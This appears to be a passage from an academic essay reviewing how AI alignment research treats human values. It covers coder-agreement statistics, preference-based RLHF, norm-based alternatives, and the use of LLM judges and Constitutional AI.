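The 82% partly reflects how the sample was chosen. At least three of the four starting papers are about training on human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. The figure describes this tradition better than it describes all AI research on values.

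The coders also disagreed on several questions:

| Question about the paper | Raw agreement | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Are values preferences or principles? | 85.5% | 0.467 |
| Does the paper define value? | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Is there one kind of value or several? | 54.0% | 0.218 |
| Are values static or dynamic? | 51.0% | 0.133 |
| Do values come from individuals or groups? | 60.8% | 0.028 |

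Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the 15 figures they list average about 70%. Coders agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, which is only modestly better than the 67% or so expected by chance if two coders each answered "no" 79% of the time.

The two main findings probably still hold. If the percentages are averages of both coders' answers, both coders found no definition in at least two-thirds of the papers, and both found that preferences stood for values in about three-quarters. The results on whether papers treat values as fixed, or as belonging to individuals, are much less certain.

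A paper about a training algorithm may not need to define value, but failing to say whose values the model should follow is a more serious omission. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the raters were a fair sample of those people or had any standing to decide for them. Ouyang and colleagues were more careful about this than most. They wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in general.

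### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, and that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their roles. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not claim to be certain about what a person wants, and would leave hard choices to that person. It would sometimes put a person's values ahead of an immediate request, and it might refuse to harm other people.

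One of their reasons is that preferences change with time and context, so a developer would have to choose which of a person's preferences to follow. Another is that people form preferences from values and reasons, which a ranking leaves out. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that impulse, social pressure and addiction also produce preferences. If a woman puts her career ahead of her relationships, a record of her choices doesn't show whether she did so out of ambition or because of social pressure.

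Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already teaches models norms, even though researchers describe it as alignment with preferences. A rater who says which response is less harmful is judging how well each response meets a standard, and may not be saying which she would like to receive. The developer can use her answer as data about the standard.

They also accept training on a single score for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people readily weigh quality against cost or correctness against length. They object to extending the method to an assistant that helps with every part of a person's life.

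A majority may not settle what a model should do. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be good evidence of what users would enjoy, but they don't show that the model should write the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who give this example, suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, averaging ratings of harm will teach the model to ignore it. A developer could give more weight to ratings from the people such material harms, who also tend to know more about its effects.

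Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. People who disagree about how to live can still agree on rules, just as drivers with different destinations can agree to stop at red lights. But a company that owns a model has more bargaining power than its users, and may get the norms it prefers for that reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many existing social norms are oppressive.

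Somebody also has to apply the norms. A rater given a rule against dangerous advice still has to recognise that the chilli recipe is dangerous. Edelman and colleagues warn that when vague written principles fail in new situations, developers have to keep patching them. They propose "thick models of value", which would record how a person's values fit together, for example that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. They say this approach is still mostly theoretical.

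*Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment* (Papyshev, 2025) draws on Dewey and other pragmatists to argue that developers should derive their principles from the observed effects of AI systems, including their failures. This would help correct norms that sound good but work badly. In the beans case, though, the developer might learn the principle only after somebody fell ill.

### The practical case for ratings

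A developer can reply that it doesn't need a theory of value to make a better model. Ratings capture qualities that people easily recognise but can't define, such as whether a poem is funny. They also cost less than running a representative panel or following users for a year. A restaurant can improve its menu by dropping the dishes that people leave on their plates, even if none of the diners has thought about nutrition.

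The results partly support this reply. People preferred the models trained on ratings in both the InstructGPT study and the later experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Those results are themselves ratings, but the improvement over GPT-3 was very likely real, since anyone who asks for a list can see whether they got one.

Ratings work best on faults that any rater can see. Training is likely to remove those faults early, so raters will miss a larger share of the faults that remain. The success of ratings with GPT-3 is therefore weaker evidence that they will improve a model that already follows instructions and writes well.

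It is also getting harder to justify human ratings by their cost, because an LLM judge is cheaper. Coyne reports that in early studies, models trained on ratings by language models did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on human ratings, or better. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans" and worry that it could remove ways for people to contest the values built into a model.

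### Judges with no needs of their own

An LLM judge doesn't have the user's needs, but that alone doesn't prevent it from making a valuation, since a doctor can value a treatment she doesn't need herself. A valuation does require some belief about the need, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Developers can at least test whether a judge's verdicts depend on facts about the user. In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, information about the user reversed the LLM judges' overall verdict, so their verdicts did depend on such facts, though that doesn't show that they were right.

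Extension suits an LLM judge because the developer supplies the values and can check the judge's results against the developer's own opinions. In Constitutional AI, a method associated with Anthropic, developers write a set of principles and a language model applies them to responses. Coyne points out that the model also draws on its training text to interpret the principles. A developer who writes "avoid harm" therefore gets an interpretation of "harm" that it didn't write and may not share.

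An LLM judge can also supply evidence about facts, if the developer has measured how often it is wrong about that kind of fact. It is less suitable as evidence about people's opinions. It may predict a survey result well, but the developer would need a survey to know that, and a thousand answers from one model are not a sample of a thousand people's opinions. The models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested leaned so heavily towards secular answers that a developer who used them in place of the public could easily overlook people who want an answer based on religious tradition.

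On Coyne's account, raters get their authority from being a representative group of the population, so an LLM judge can't have authority of its own. But it can apply what such a group has decided. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, which may be chosen for being representative, selects the principles. A panel might decide that a model may explain how to open a padlock unless the user says it belongs to someone else. An LLM judge could then check ten thousand responses against that rule, which the panel wouldn't have time to do.
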